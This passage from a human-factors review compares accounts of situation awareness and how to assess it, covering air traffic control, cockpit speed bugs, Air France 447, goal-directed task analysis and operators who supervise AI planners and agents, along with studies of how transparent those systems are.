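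A record of where the controllers looked helps explain the delay. If the second controller looked at the pair of aircraft early on and not again until the sixth minute, she checked too rarely for the speed at which they were closing. If she looked every minute, she may have misjudged the closing speed, or judged it correctly and dealt with something more urgent first, but the eye record alone can't distinguish between these two explanations. Joost de Winter and colleagues have since developed a score based on where people look in relation to what is happening in the task.

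In his chapter for Garland and Endsley's volume, Flach also argues that an experiment has to preserve the limits that matter in the real job, because otherwise it measures something else. He cites researchers who tried hard to bias experts working in their own field and had little effect, but people doing an artificial laboratory task quickly pick up what the experimenter expects. He accepts that every measurement disturbs what it measures, and recommends using several different kinds of measurement.

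The case for measuring SA by questioning operators remains strong. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, identified 38 tools and found the best evidence of validity for these techniques. It also found that they best fit the most widely adopted definition of SA, but supporters of the relational account do not accept that definition. According to the review, observers' ratings can help assess behaviour, and physiological measures can help track changes over time. Both suit the relational account better than questions do. The review recommends choosing a tool to match the concept of SA and the purpose of the assessment.

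### Does the relational account merge SA with performance?

Endsley raised this objection before Smith and Hancock's article appeared. In her closing remarks in Gilson and colleagues' volume, she explained that she keeps decisions and performance out of SA because different factors affect each of them and each needs a different remedy. She later reported in Garland and Endsley's volume that, in a study of human error in aircraft accidents, 26.6 per cent involved poor decisions by crews who appeared to have adequate SA. Teaching those crews to scan their instruments better would probably have helped them little. A definition that counts action as part of SA puts them in the same category as crews who never saw the problem.

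US Air Force researchers encountered this difficulty when they developed the Global Implicit Measure. They used a task analysis to determine what a pilot should be achieving at each stage of a mission, then compared this with what the pilot did from moment to moment. In early tests, the measure distinguished between two cockpit designs. But when a pilot failed to do something, the researchers could not tell from the score whether the pilot was unaware it was needed or unable to do it.

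Smith and Hancock's best reply is the distinction between competence and performance. One timely instruction may be luck, but competence should show up across situations that are new to the controller. An assessor can test for it with the pairs in the table. A controller who has only learned to act at 20 miles will intervene with both A and B, and will leave C too long. One who has adapted to the risk will act on A and C and leave B and D alone for now. This prediction can fail, so the reasoning is not circular. The test does not fully answer Endsley, because the assessor still has to ask questions to find out whether a controller who failed it misread the speeds or read them correctly and chose badly.

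Measuring SA this way is also hard because the assessor needs a defensible standard for every situation, and most jobs have nothing as definite as a five-mile limit. For example, it is hard to say how often someone should check a system that fails twice a year. Goals can also conflict, as when a controller must choose between a safer route and a shorter one. Smith and Hancock sketched only two dimensions of the risk space and wrote of what it could do "when fully developed". However, assessors who use the state account face much of the same work. They also have to decide what the operator needs to know, and a list of questions can hide a failure to do so properly.

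The situated approach has its own problem when displays fail. On 28 April 2025, controllers handling traffic for Newark airport in New Jersey lost their radar and radio for up to 90 seconds. Knowing where on the screen to find an aircraft's height was useless then. Chiappe and colleagues can reply that they never denied that operators store some information, and that a sensible operator would store whatever would be dangerous to lose. That reply suggests that the assessor should decide beforehand which facts operators must still know if the display fails, and ask about those with the screen blank. For other facts, the assessor can fairly leave the screen on and time the answers.

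### How far apart the two accounts are

Some of the dispute comes from misunderstanding other researchers' views. In Gilson and colleagues' volume, Smith and Hancock cite Endsley as an example of someone who defines SA as a process, but she uses the term only for the resulting knowledge. In the same volume, she says this knowledge is a product of both the individual and the environment, including the system's design. CHAAT presents the situated approach as an addition to her model.

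Later researchers have easily combined the relational view of awareness with mental models. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) describes a model of awareness in teams of people and AI systems, which Gao and colleagues published in 2023. The model uses Neisser's loop and Smith and Hancock's work to describe each team member, and gives each one a mental model that directs its actions.

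Endsley and Smith and Hancock still disagree about whether SA must direct action. A controller might know that pair A will reach the limit in under two minutes, say so when asked, and do nothing. Endsley would credit her with good SA and look for the fault in her decision. Smith and Hancock would not credit her with good SA, because they require SA to direct action towards the goals of the task.

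## Defining awareness as a property of the whole human-machine system

Endsley disagrees with Smith and Hancock about action, but both sides assess one person at a time. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and their collaborators assess the whole set of people and devices that do a job together. They call their view *distributed situation awareness* and define SA as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". Knowledge is activated when the task requires it, and it may be in a pilot's memory, on a display or in a computer. They consider a system's SA good when each member, human or not, gets the right information at the right time.

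### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

The idea draws on *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), by the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins. Hutchins was a pilot and had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. He noticed that a cockpit is easier to study than a mind because many of the things in it that carry information are visible.

His example is an airliner slowing down to land. A wing shaped for fast flight stalls at low speed, meaning that it no longer produces enough lift, so the crew have to change its shape by extending panels called slats and flaps. The lowest safe speed for each wing setting depends on the aircraft's weight, so pilots cannot learn one set of numbers for every flight. On a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the crew handle this in three steps:

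1. Some 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a gauge (say, 121,600 pounds) and opens a booklet at the card for 122,000. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128.
2. That pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot slides four markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of their own airspeed dial.
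3. As the aircraft slows, the needle approaches the first bug. The pilot flying calls for the next wing setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever.

Once the bugs are in place, neither pilot has to remember "177". Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the bugs a memory aid, because they do nothing for the pilot's memory. They let the pilot judge how close a needle is to a marker instead of recalling a number. The cockpit, which includes the pilots, the card and the dials, does the remembering.

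If an assessor blanked the dials and asked the pilots for the four speeds, they would probably fail. Stanton and colleagues ask whether that would mean the pilots had poor SA. Supporters of the situated approach would say no, because the pilots know where to look. Under the system account, the assessor would also examine the card and the bugs. For example, if the crew open the booklet at the wrong card, all eight bugs will agree with one another but be wrong. The card has its weight printed on it and sits a few inches from the weight gauge, so either pilot could catch the mistake by comparing the two, and the assessor would want to know whether either does.

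Hutchins was writing about memory and called his description "somewhat stylized". Artman and Garbis applied this kind of analysis to situation awareness in 1998, and Stanton's group published its own model in 2006. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* calls Hutchins's approach an advance on studying pilots individually, but argues that it still does not adequately describe how the cockpit works as a joint system.

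### Shared knowledge and compatible knowledge

Endsley defines SA in teams only in terms of what people know. The National Academies cite her two definitions. *Team SA* is the degree to which every member has the SA that their own responsibilities require. *Shared SA* is the degree to which members have the same SA where their requirements overlap. For example, two officers may both need the weather forecast, but one needs to know how it will affect aircraft and the other how it will affect supply trucks. An assessor can measure team SA by questioning each officer about their own job, and shared SA by comparing their answers about the forecast. The assessor still has to check the answers against the ground truth, because the officers can agree and both be wrong.

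Stanton and colleagues doubt that people share awareness even when they have the same information. Two pilots who hear the same instruction from a controller interpret it in light of their different jobs, so they understand the situation differently. Stanton's group calls the exchange of information a *transaction* and says the resulting understandings need to be *compatible*, meaning that they fit together well enough for the work to succeed.

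This is closer to Endsley's view than one might expect from the dispute between them, since her team SA also allows members to know different things. The larger differences are that Stanton's group counts devices as members and studies the exchanges between members. Compatibility is also harder to score than agreement, because an analyst has to know both jobs well to tell whether two members' different understandings are compatible, whereas anyone can check whether two answers match.

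### Drawing the network

Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure?* (2016), explain how to map a system's awareness from transcripts and reports. The analyst divides the events into phases, picks out the concepts in the text for each phase, and links those that the text connects. For example, if a sentence describes a pilot briefing a colleague on turbulence and flight level, the analyst links "briefing" to "turbulence" and to "flight level". The analyst can then work out who or what had each piece of information, and which pieces someone needed but did not have.

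Salmon and colleagues sort failed transactions into four kinds. An absent transaction never took place, an inappropriate one passed on wrong information, an incomplete one left something out, and in a misunderstood one the receiver misinterpreted the information. If the logs include times, an analyst can also look for information that arrived too late.

Suppose an operator supervises an AI agent that controls the chlorine pump at a water treatment plant. At 14:00 a technician unplugs the chlorine sensor to clean it and records this in the maintenance log. The control system keeps displaying the last reading, 0.8 milligrams per litre. At 14:05 the water flow rises by half. The agent should add more chlorine, but it relies only on the sensor, so it changes nothing and reports that chlorine is on target. Under-treated water reaches the outlet at 14:20. At 14:25 the technician happens to phone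 the operator, who closes the outlet.

| Information | From | To | Needed by | Arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is unplugged | Technician | AI agent | 14:05 | Never | Absent |
| The sensor is unplugged | Technician | Operator | 14:20 | 14:25 | Five minutes late |
| The flow has risen | Flow meter | Operator | 14:20 | 14:05 | In time |
| The chlorine level | AI agent | Operator | 14:20 | 14:06 | Inappropriate (old reading) |

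For twenty minutes, the technician knew that the sensor was off and the operator knew that the flow had risen. Anyone who had both facts could have worked out that the chlorine was falling, but nobody had both. An assessor who questioned the operator at 14:10 would have learned that he believed the level was 0.8. The agent had the same figure, so the two agreed on a level that was wrong.

The table also shows why the error happened and suggests some cheap repairs, such as connecting the agent to the maintenance log or blanking the reading when someone unplugs the sensor. It does not show whether the operator should have suspected a problem when the flow rose by half and the chlorine reading did not change. To judge that, the assessor has to find out what the operator understood about the plant.

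An AI agent needs an extra check. Even if the plant connected it to the log, the agent might receive the entry about the sensor and act no differently. The assessor can test this by simulating the same half hour with and without the entry and comparing how much chlorine the agent pumps. This test would be less reliable with a human operator, who would remember the first run.

### Air France 447

Salmon and colleagues applied their method to Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators reported that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure and did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. Salmon and colleagues argue that the aircraft and crew, as one system, lost SA.

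Their first phase ends when the autopilot disconnected. At about 2:02 a.m. the captain left for a scheduled rest without settling the two co-pilots' roles or telling them how to cross the storm zone ahead, although one of them was worried about it and wanted to climb above the cloud. The failure began with an exchange between devices, when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed and false readings reached the flight computers. The autopilot then disconnected, and alarms alerted the pilots to this but not to the cause.

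The second phase lasted about 97 seconds. The pilot flying pulled back on his sidestick, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. In an A330 the other pilot cannot easily see that stick, and the pilot flying did not explain what he was trying to do. The display that should have given them a procedure instead showed a series of confusing messages. The flight controls had switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, and the pilots may not have realised this. A stall warning sounded 75 times before the end of the flight, and the crew never discussed it, according to the investigators. Air traffic control might have noticed the loss of height, but the aircraft had failed to connect to the centre in Dakar.

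In the third phase, the captain returned and tried to work out what was wrong. At 2:13:40 the pilot flying told him, in effect, "I've been holding the stick back the whole time." The other pilot took control and pushed the nose down, but the recording ended 49 seconds later.

Salmon and colleagues list fifteen examples of failed transactions, ten of them absent. They therefore propose, for example, that pilots tell each other what they are doing with the controls, and that the sidesticks give feedback so that one pilot can tell what the other is doing. An investigator who concluded only that "the crew lost SA" would be more likely to recommend retraining.

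The analysis has some weaknesses. It relies on the official report, so the concepts it identifies as missing are mostly things that investigators, who knew the outcome, thought the crew should have known. A third analyst, working independently, agreed with the first two on 91 per cent of the concepts in the networks but on only 75 per cent of the missing ones, which matter most for explaining the crash. The team did not calculate agreement on the links between concepts.

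The network also doesn't explain why trained pilots would fail to respond to a warning that sounded 75 times. Salmon and colleagues class this failure as a misunderstood transaction, which names the problem without explaining it. Stanton and colleagues suggest that the pilot flying may have taken the noise and shaking as signs that the aircraft was going too fast, and raised the nose to slow it down. This explanation relies on one pilot's beliefs, which the state account handles more directly. Flach's warning about circular reasoning applies to "the system lost SA" as much as to "the crew lost SA", although the specific failures, such as the hidden sidestick, do help explain the accident.

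### Giving a team an obstacle

In a method Nancy Cooke and Jamie Gorman published with Jennifer Winner in 2006, the assessor decides which team members could notice an unexpected obstacle and who must respond, then introduces it while the team is working. Observers record who notices, who tells whom, and whether the right people act, without reconstructing a network afterwards.

Suppose three people are operating a simulated drone, and the assessor cuts the link that carries the navigator's messages to the pilot. A good team will notice that the messages have stopped and send them through the camera operator. If all three notice but none of them reroutes the messages, each has good knowledge and the team still fails. Because the assessor created the obstacle, the ground truth is known. As with the Air Force's Global Implicit Measure, a team that fails to act may still have noticed the problem,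 but a record of each step at least shows how far the team got.

Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and Cooke used this approach in a 2017 study of teams operating a simulated drone, some of which had a software agent as the pilot. The teams with the software pilot volunteered and requested less information than the all-human teams did. Teams whose members volunteered information tended to deal better with the obstacles and perform better overall, but this correlation does not prove that a more forthcoming agent would have improved the results. The software also had a much poorer command of language than current AI agents, so researchers would need to test current agents afresh.

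### When planners at a distance remember more

Supporters of the state and system accounts can read the results of one experiment on military-style planning in opposite ways. Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2009), in *How can we support the commander's involvement in the planning process?*, put 108 people into 36 teams of three and gave them a planning task based on chess. The teams worked both face to face and at a distance, using various communication technologies. At a distance, they took about as long and had about the same overall workload, but they made considerably more moves, were under more time pressure, and did better on a surprise recall test.

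Face-to-face conversation was associated with the lower recall scores here, although one might expect the richest medium available to produce the best awareness. This matters for SAGAT, which also has people answer from memory with their displays blanked.

On the system account, people in the same room can rely on their colleagues and the board for some information instead of remembering it themselves, so low individual scores may be a sign of an efficient team. A supporter of the state account could answer that the scores are correct and that planners who made fewer moves had learned less about the game. This objection is serious, because the extra moves gave the distant teams more practice with the material they had to recall. Researchers could separate the two explanations by holding the number of moves constant and letting each team answer together with the board in view. If the face-to-face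 teams then scored as well as the distant teams, the information had been available in the system.

### Can a display be aware of anything?

Endsley rejected the system account in her 2015 review. "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else," she wrote. She regards a display as a source of SA, and says that information the decision maker does not know about is not SA. She also thinks that calling SA a property of the system implies that the information only has to be somewhere in the system. That would be a bad standard. On flight 447, for example, the aircraft's computers had the position of the sidestick throughout, but the pilot who needed that information did not have it.

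Her second objection does not apply to Stanton's group, which requires information to reach whoever needs it. Salmon and colleagues count the sidestick as a failure because it did not meet this requirement. Supporters reply to her first objection that awareness emerges from the whole system, so they are not committed to saying that a speed bug is aware of anything. They do not always keep to this position. Salmon and colleagues, for example, write that the frozen tubes "lost awareness" of the airspeed. The tubes gave false readings, and the analysis requires no more than that. An assessor can draw the same network and still say that devices only hold information, while people are aware of it.

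AI agents are a harder case. Endsley allowed that an artefact could have SA, but only if it were itself "a cognizant and independent decision maker". In 2022 the National Academies committee that she chaired wrote that AI systems will need SA of the world, themselves and their teammates. The committee used "self-awareness" to mean only that an AI system can track its own performance and capabilities, and said that this does not imply consciousness. *Distributed situation awareness* (2022), a retrospective on Stanton's work, argues that his model was controversial when he introduced it but has become increasingly relevant to modern systems.

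An assessor can ask both the agent and the operator at the water plant whether the chlorine sensor is working, and score their answers against the sensor's actual state, without deciding whether the agent is conscious. But the agent might correctly answer that the sensor has failed and still set the pump by its frozen reading, so the assessor also has to check what the agent does.

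## Listing what the operator must be aware of, including the AI itself

An assessor will ask the operator at the water plant about the chlorine sensor only if the sensor is on a list of things the operator needs to know. Researchers often compile such lists of SA requirements through *goal-directed task analysis* (GDTA), in which an analyst interviews experts about a job. Endsley, in *Determining SA Requirements*, starts with the goals of the job, then asks what decisions each goal involves and what information each decision needs.

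### From interviews to a goal tree

Debra Jones and Endsley wrote the instructions for GDTA in Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005), a handbook of methods for studying how experts think. The analyst first reads manuals and job descriptions, partly to learn the vocabulary, but these documents leave a lot out. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the floors she could see on buildings downtown. If the tenth floor was hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not be taking off until after lunch. A formal procedure is unlikely to include that rule, but an analyst could learn it by asking her how she worked.

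Condensed a little, the rest of the procedure runs as follows:

1. Interview experts one at a time, for no more than two hours each, and ask what the job is meant to achieve.
2. Sort the notes into one overall goal, typically three to six main goals, and subgoals under those.
3. Under each subgoal, write the decisions as questions that require the operator to combine information. "How will the weather affect our troops?" qualifies. A question with a yes-or-no answer usually does not, and neither does one that asks for a single fact.
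4. For each decision, list what the operator must perceive, understand and predict.
5. Show part of the draft to another expert, revise it, and repeat until the tree is complete.
6. Send the result to a larger group of experts, and watch people do the job. If they look for something that is not on the list, find out why.

Interviewing experts well depends largely on the follow-up questions. Experts tend to name raw data, such as altitude. When the interviewer asks why they need it, they explain that they use it to judge how far the aircraft is from its assigned height or from the ground. Both distances are Level 2 requirements. When an expert starts with a conclusion, such as "enemy strengths", the interviewer needs to ask what information goes into it. Hoffman reports that experts give better answers about a particular case than about how they usually reason, so "walk me through your most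 recent problem" is a good way to begin.

A GDTA commonly takes three to ten sessions, and Jones and Endsley admit that it involves a fair degree of subjectivity. How analysts turn their notes into a tree is especially unclear. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis* (2024), a post on a professional forum for human-factors specialists, a practitioner who had found no details in the literature asked how colleagues had done it. Two analysts could easily draw different trees from the same interviews. Having each draw one independently would at least show where they disagree.

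### A goal tree for supervising a route planner

Suppose a dispatcher supervises an AI system that plans routes for vans carrying blood to hospitals. At 14:10, one van is on its way to a hospital that needs the blood by 15:00. Its planned route crosses a bridge, with an estimated arrival at 14:42. Police closed the bridge at 14:05, but the system's traffic data date from 13:35. At 14:20 the van will pass the last turn-off for another crossing. If it turns off there, it will arrive at 14:57, but if it drives to the bridge and has to come back, it won't arrive until 15:17.

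The top of the goal tree might look like this:

- **Overall goal:** Hospitals have the blood they need when they need it
  - **1.0** Deliver each order before its deadline
    - **1.1** Keep every van on a workable route
    - **1.2** Limit the harm from late deliveries
  - **2.0** Keep the blood at a safe temperature
  - **3.0** Match the vans to the most urgent orders

"Phone the driver" does not belong in the tree, because it is a task, and a new system might send the driver a message instead. Subgoal 1.1 involves at least two decisions:

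| Decision | Perceive | Understand | Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will road conditions affect this delivery? | The van's position, the deadline, the closed bridge | The van cannot use its planned route | Arrival at 14:57 or 15:17, depending on where it turns |
| How far can the dispatcher rely on the planner's route? | The route, and the time of the last traffic update | The route does not take the closure into account | The planner will not redirect the van before 14:20 |

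The second decision exists only because there is an AI planner, and an analyst who followed the instructions exactly might miss it. Jones and Endsley recommend listing requirements without reference to technology, because goals outlast the systems people use to reach them. Pilots, they say, navigate very differently in an automated cockpit but need essentially the same information, such as their location. This is sensible advice for designing a new cockpit, but it leaves out items that matter when assessing a pilot in an existing one, such as the descent mode of the A320 near Strasbourg, which a pilot flying by hand has no reason to know. An assessor can draw the tree without reference to technology and then go through every decision again, asking what the operator needs to know about the machine.

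For this second pass, the instructions let the analyst define a group of facts once and refer to it by name when many decisions need it. Jones and Endsley do this with the weather in an army example. The dispatcher's tree could have a "planner" group, which the analyst would attach to every decision that relies on the AI.

A GDTA also includes information that operators want but no current system supplies, so it describes what Pew called ideal SA. If the dispatcher does not know the age of the traffic data because her screen does not show it, that is a shortcoming of the screen.

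For his dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 ships' navigators to list what they must be aware of to avoid collisions. He used the list to decide what an automated collision-avoidance system should show its supervisor. Five navigators helped refine the displays, and 34 took part in an experiment to test them.

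### Listing the limits of the work

*Cognitive work analysis* starts from the environment instead of the operator's goals. Kim Vicente set out the method in a 1999 book that built on Jens Rasmussen's research. He compared a task analysis to a set of directions, which is easier to follow, and an analysis of the work environment to a map, which is more useful when a road is closed.

In the first phase, *work domain analysis*, the analyst describes the work at several levels, from its purposes down to physical objects, and links each item to what it serves and what it depends on. For the blood deliveries, the top-level purpose is to keep hospitals supplied with blood. The next level covers limits, such as how long a box stays cold and how many hours a driver may legally work, followed by functions such as transport and storage, and finally the vans, refrigerators and roads. According to Hoffman,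 analysts rely heavily on documents in this phase and use experts to confirm and refine the result. Later phases cover tasks, strategies, the division of work and the skills people need.

The map can reveal options that nobody mentioned in an interview. For example, the van gets blood to the hospital, but a neighbouring hospital could also lend some. The map is also useful for new AI systems, because GDTA depends on experts and there may be nobody who has supervised the system before. An analyst can work out many of the limits from the roads, the vans and the software before the first dispatcher starts work.

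The method suits the relational account, in which assessors judge operators by how well they adapt to such limits. Under that account, 14:20 is the most important fact in the example, and the assessor can check whether the dispatcher redirected the van before then. But a map contains hundreds of facts and does not show which ones she needs at 14:10, so it does not provide a set of test questions. An assessor who holds the state account still needs a goal tree, and can use the map to look for gaps in the tree.

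### What an AI adds to the list

In 2022 the National Academies committee recommended that research on people's awareness of AI systems consider a particular set of items. Applied to the dispatcher, with some invented details about the planner, they become questions with definite answers:

| What to know about the AI | Question at 14:10 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Status and assignments | Which vans is the planner routing? | All except van 4, which a colleague has taken over |
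| Goals | What is it trying to minimise? | Total driving time, not lateness |
| Task status | Is it working on a new route for this van? | No |
| Validity of its data | How old are its traffic data? | 35 minutes |
| Confidence | How likely does it rate arrival by 15:00? | 95 per cent, calculated without the closure |
| Ability to do the task | Can it avoid a closure that is missing from its data? | No |
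| Next action | Where will it send the van at the turn-off? | Straight on, to the bridge |

The committee meant this as a research agenda and had not tested it as a checklist, but it is still a good way to catch omissions. For instance, a dispatcher who had never thought about the planner's goals might assume it prioritizes urgent orders.

Covering confidence takes more than one question. The National Academies committee follows Endsley and Jones in separating uncertainty about the data, what the data mean, what will happen, and whether a chosen action will work. The planner's 95 per cent may be a fair estimate of how much travel times vary on an open road, but it does not cover the chance that the data are out of date, which is the uncertainty that matters here.

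Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) provides a framework for the information that people and AI systems need to share. In a talk on the same subject, *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley distinguishes between taskwork SA, agent SA and teamwork SA. For the dispatcher, taskwork SA covers the van, the bridge and the deadline, and agent SA covers the planner. Teamwork SA would include who is supposed to act. The dispatcher might know about the closure and that the planner's data are old, but still wait because she thinks her colleague is redirecting the van.

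Endsley also separates *display transparency*, which keeps the operator up to date on what the AI is doing and about to do, from *explainability*, which mostly covers why it did something earlier. She expects displays to support SA directly, and explanations to improve the operator's mental model for next time. The mental model is harder to maintain if the AI keeps learning, because explanations that were correct can become outdated. The assessor therefore has to recheck the answer key whenever the developer updates the system.

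### Two frameworks for describing the AI

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model of what an AI agent should show its operator, with three levels based on Endsley's. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) also used three levels, but to describe what a person needs explained.

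| Level | Chen and colleagues: what the system shows | Sanneman and Shah: what the person needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans: "Heading for the bridge to save driving time" | What it did or is doing, including inputs and outputs: "Chose the bridge, using traffic data from 13:35" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered: "The other crossing is 15 minutes slower" | Why it did so, and how that relates to its goals: "The bridge gives the shortest driving time" |
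| 3 | Predicted results, chance of success and uncertainty: "Arrival at 14:42; 95 per cent likely by 15:00" | What it will do next, or would do in other circumstances: "A bridge delay of over 15 minutes would change the route" |

The levels in Chen's model describe what is on the screen, and a dispatcher can have all of it in front of her without taking any of it in. An assessor who checks the display against the model therefore still has to assess the operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) later extended the model to two-way communication, so that an operator who sees that the agent has planned around an unimportant constraint can tell the agent to ignore it.

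Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023) write in *Navigating Team Cognition* that Chen's model also leaves open how best to draw attention to changes. They propose a display that shows how departures from the plan affect goals. For the dispatcher, it might show that an 18-minute margin has shrunk to 3 minutes, instead of just giving a new arrival time. So far the display is a concept with a rough drawing, and they leave testing to future work.

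Sanneman and Shah recommend a GDTA for each user, because people who work with the same AI may need to know different things about it. In their example, a rover on another planet uses a learned policy to search for water, while an engineer monitors its health and a scientist monitors its research. They suggest asking the engineer for the battery level (Level 1), the power needed to reach the next site (Level 2), and whether the battery will last through the journey and the work there (Level 3).

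These are good questions about the rover, but an engineer could answer all of them without knowing how the AI makes its choices. By Sanneman and Shah's own definition of Level 3, the assessor should also ask what-if questions such as "Where would the rover go next if the battery fell to 30 per cent?" These questions are the most useful difference between their framework and Chen's.

Answers to what-if questions can also be checked more reliably than answers to "why" questions. The planner's log records what it did, but for a complex learned system there may be no reliable record of why. Sanneman and Shah's examples of Level 2 explanations include LIME, a technique that fits a simpler model to a complicated one to show which features mattered most for a particular output. A dispatcher who repeats such an explanation correctly has understood it, but the explanation may not describe the planner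 accurately. The assessor can score the what-if question by running a copy of the planner with a longer delay on the bridge and seeing whether the route changes.

### Experiments with more transparent systems

A system that shows its operator what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen should make these questions easier to answer. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems. Their search ended in January 2021, though the review only appeared in a print issue in 2024. Nine experiments measured SA, and these found that transparency either improved it or had no effect. Only two of the 17 found that transparency increased workload, and several found a reduction.

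The benefits of transparency depended on the operator's job. When people judged an AI's proposals, transparency generally helped them accept good ones and reject bad ones without increasing their workload, but only one of these studies measured SA. When people supervised a system and could take over, SA and performance tended to improve. When people only monitored a system, the results were unclear, and hardly any studies measured performance, because the participants had nothing to do except watch.

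The evidence is weaker than this summary may suggest. Twelve of the studies used people who were not experts in the job, often students, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Some studies that found no effect on workload may have been too small to detect one. Reporting was also too uneven for the reviewers to combine the results statistically.

In one of the monitoring experiments, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that people understood the robot's reasoning better, and predicted its actions better, when its display included predictions as well as plans and reasons. The improvement in comprehension was modest, as the display accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding the robot's uncertainty did not help any further, and workload did not differ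 between the displays. The improvement in prediction is not very surprising, since participants could read the robot's own predictions. These gains in SA show that participants took in the display, but not that they would notice when the robot was wrong.

An experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues came closer to testing that. Participants used an agent's advice to choose plans for unmanned vehicles, and the advice was sometimes wrong. According to the National Academies, when the agent displayed its reasoning, correct use of its advice rose by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Adding predictions and uncertainty raised correct use by only another 2 per cent, but correct rejection by another 14. Uncertainty was therefore useful mainly for catching mistakes, which is a large part of a supervisor's job. It may have made no difference with the squad robot because nobody there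 had to accept or reject anything.

More information can also do harm. The US Army's RoboLeader agent recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. In one experiment, access to its reasoning made participants less complacent about its advice, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again. In a second experiment, participants had more information about their surroundings, and access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency.

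Displays that show what an AI agent is doing may make its supervisors worse at detecting problems in the system it controls. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three nuclear control room experiments, which used licensed operators according to van de Merwe and colleagues. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. Operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported a lower workload. In the third, an agent-like system carried out a cold start of the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. SA and workload did not change, and operators became worse at detecting problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their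 attention away. If so, an assessor who asked operators only about the agent would have missed the decline in their monitoring of the plant.

Two newer studies used collision avoidance at sea. In van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), 34 navigators interpreted an automated system's decisions in 16 traffic situations, at four levels of transparency. SA improved as transparency increased, and workload did not rise. In heavy traffic, transparency made up for the loss of comprehension that complexity otherwise caused. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when it displayed its reasoning. The dispatcher, who has ten minutes, has time for some extra reading, but a supervisor with a few seconds might be better off seeing just the planned action.

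Some of the information may not need to be on the screen. Before a simplified collision-avoidance task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants which features of the traffic an imperfect decision aid used. People who received this explanation followed the aid's advice more often and performed better. This supports researchers who think that people in fast-moving jobs should learn how an AI works during training or briefings, because they will be too busy to study it later. Explaining the AI beforehand does not help with facts that change during the job, such as the age of the planner's data.

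### Mistakes in turning the list into a test

Easily scored questions, such as where a van is, can miss differences between displays, though assessors are often tempted to rely on them. In the squad robot experiment, comprehension and prediction scores differed significantly between the displays, but Level 1 scores did not. Researchers who had asked only about the robot's location and resources would have concluded that the displays were equally good. An assessor can avoid this mistake by drawing questions from every important decision in the goal tree and from all three levels, whether she asks them with the screens blank or visible. It matters little which level she assigns a question to. Jones and Endsley regard the levels as an aid to thinking, and point out that the separation between two aircraft can be a Level 2 or a Level 3 requirement.

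An assessor can also easily leave out the AI's state, especially when reusing a list written when people did the job by hand. A dispatcher could answer every question about vans, roads and deadlines correctly but wrongly assume that the AI planner was about to redirect a van. She would get a perfect score even though she needed to step in and redirect the van herself.

A subtler mistake is to give every item in the tree the same weight. The items are unranked because priorities change with the situation. The tree also combines the needs of many experts, because Jones and Endsley keep items that only some experts use. *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions* (2017), a study of nautical traffic management, found that the SA people need depends considerably on the context and the operator.

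Suppose the assessor asks two dispatchers ten questions at 14:10, including whether the planner's route takes the closure into account. Dispatcher A gets only that question wrong, while Dispatcher B gets it right but misses four others, such as how much fuel the van has. With equal weights, A scores 90 per cent and B scores 60, although only B has a reason to redirect the van.

Weighting the questions is of limited help, because the ranking then depends on a weight that the assessor has chosen more or less arbitrarily. If the crucial question counts five times as much as each of the others, B leads with 10 out of 14 (71 per cent) to A's 9 (64 per cent). If it counts three times as much, A leads with 9 out of 12 to B's 8.

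It is better to report the crucial items separately, so that knowing about minor ones, such as fuel, cannot make up for missing a crucial one. To identify the crucial items, the assessor can ask whether a wrong belief about each item would change what the operator ought to do at that moment. Laws on human oversight may make some other items compulsory. The assessor has to select the items before the test, and do so for each moment at which she will ask questions. At 14:10, for example, the dispatcher must know that the planner will send the van straight on at the turn-off. By 14:25 the van has passed the turn-off, and the dispatcher needs to know how late the blood will be and whether another hospital can lend some.

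## Asking the operator questions during the task

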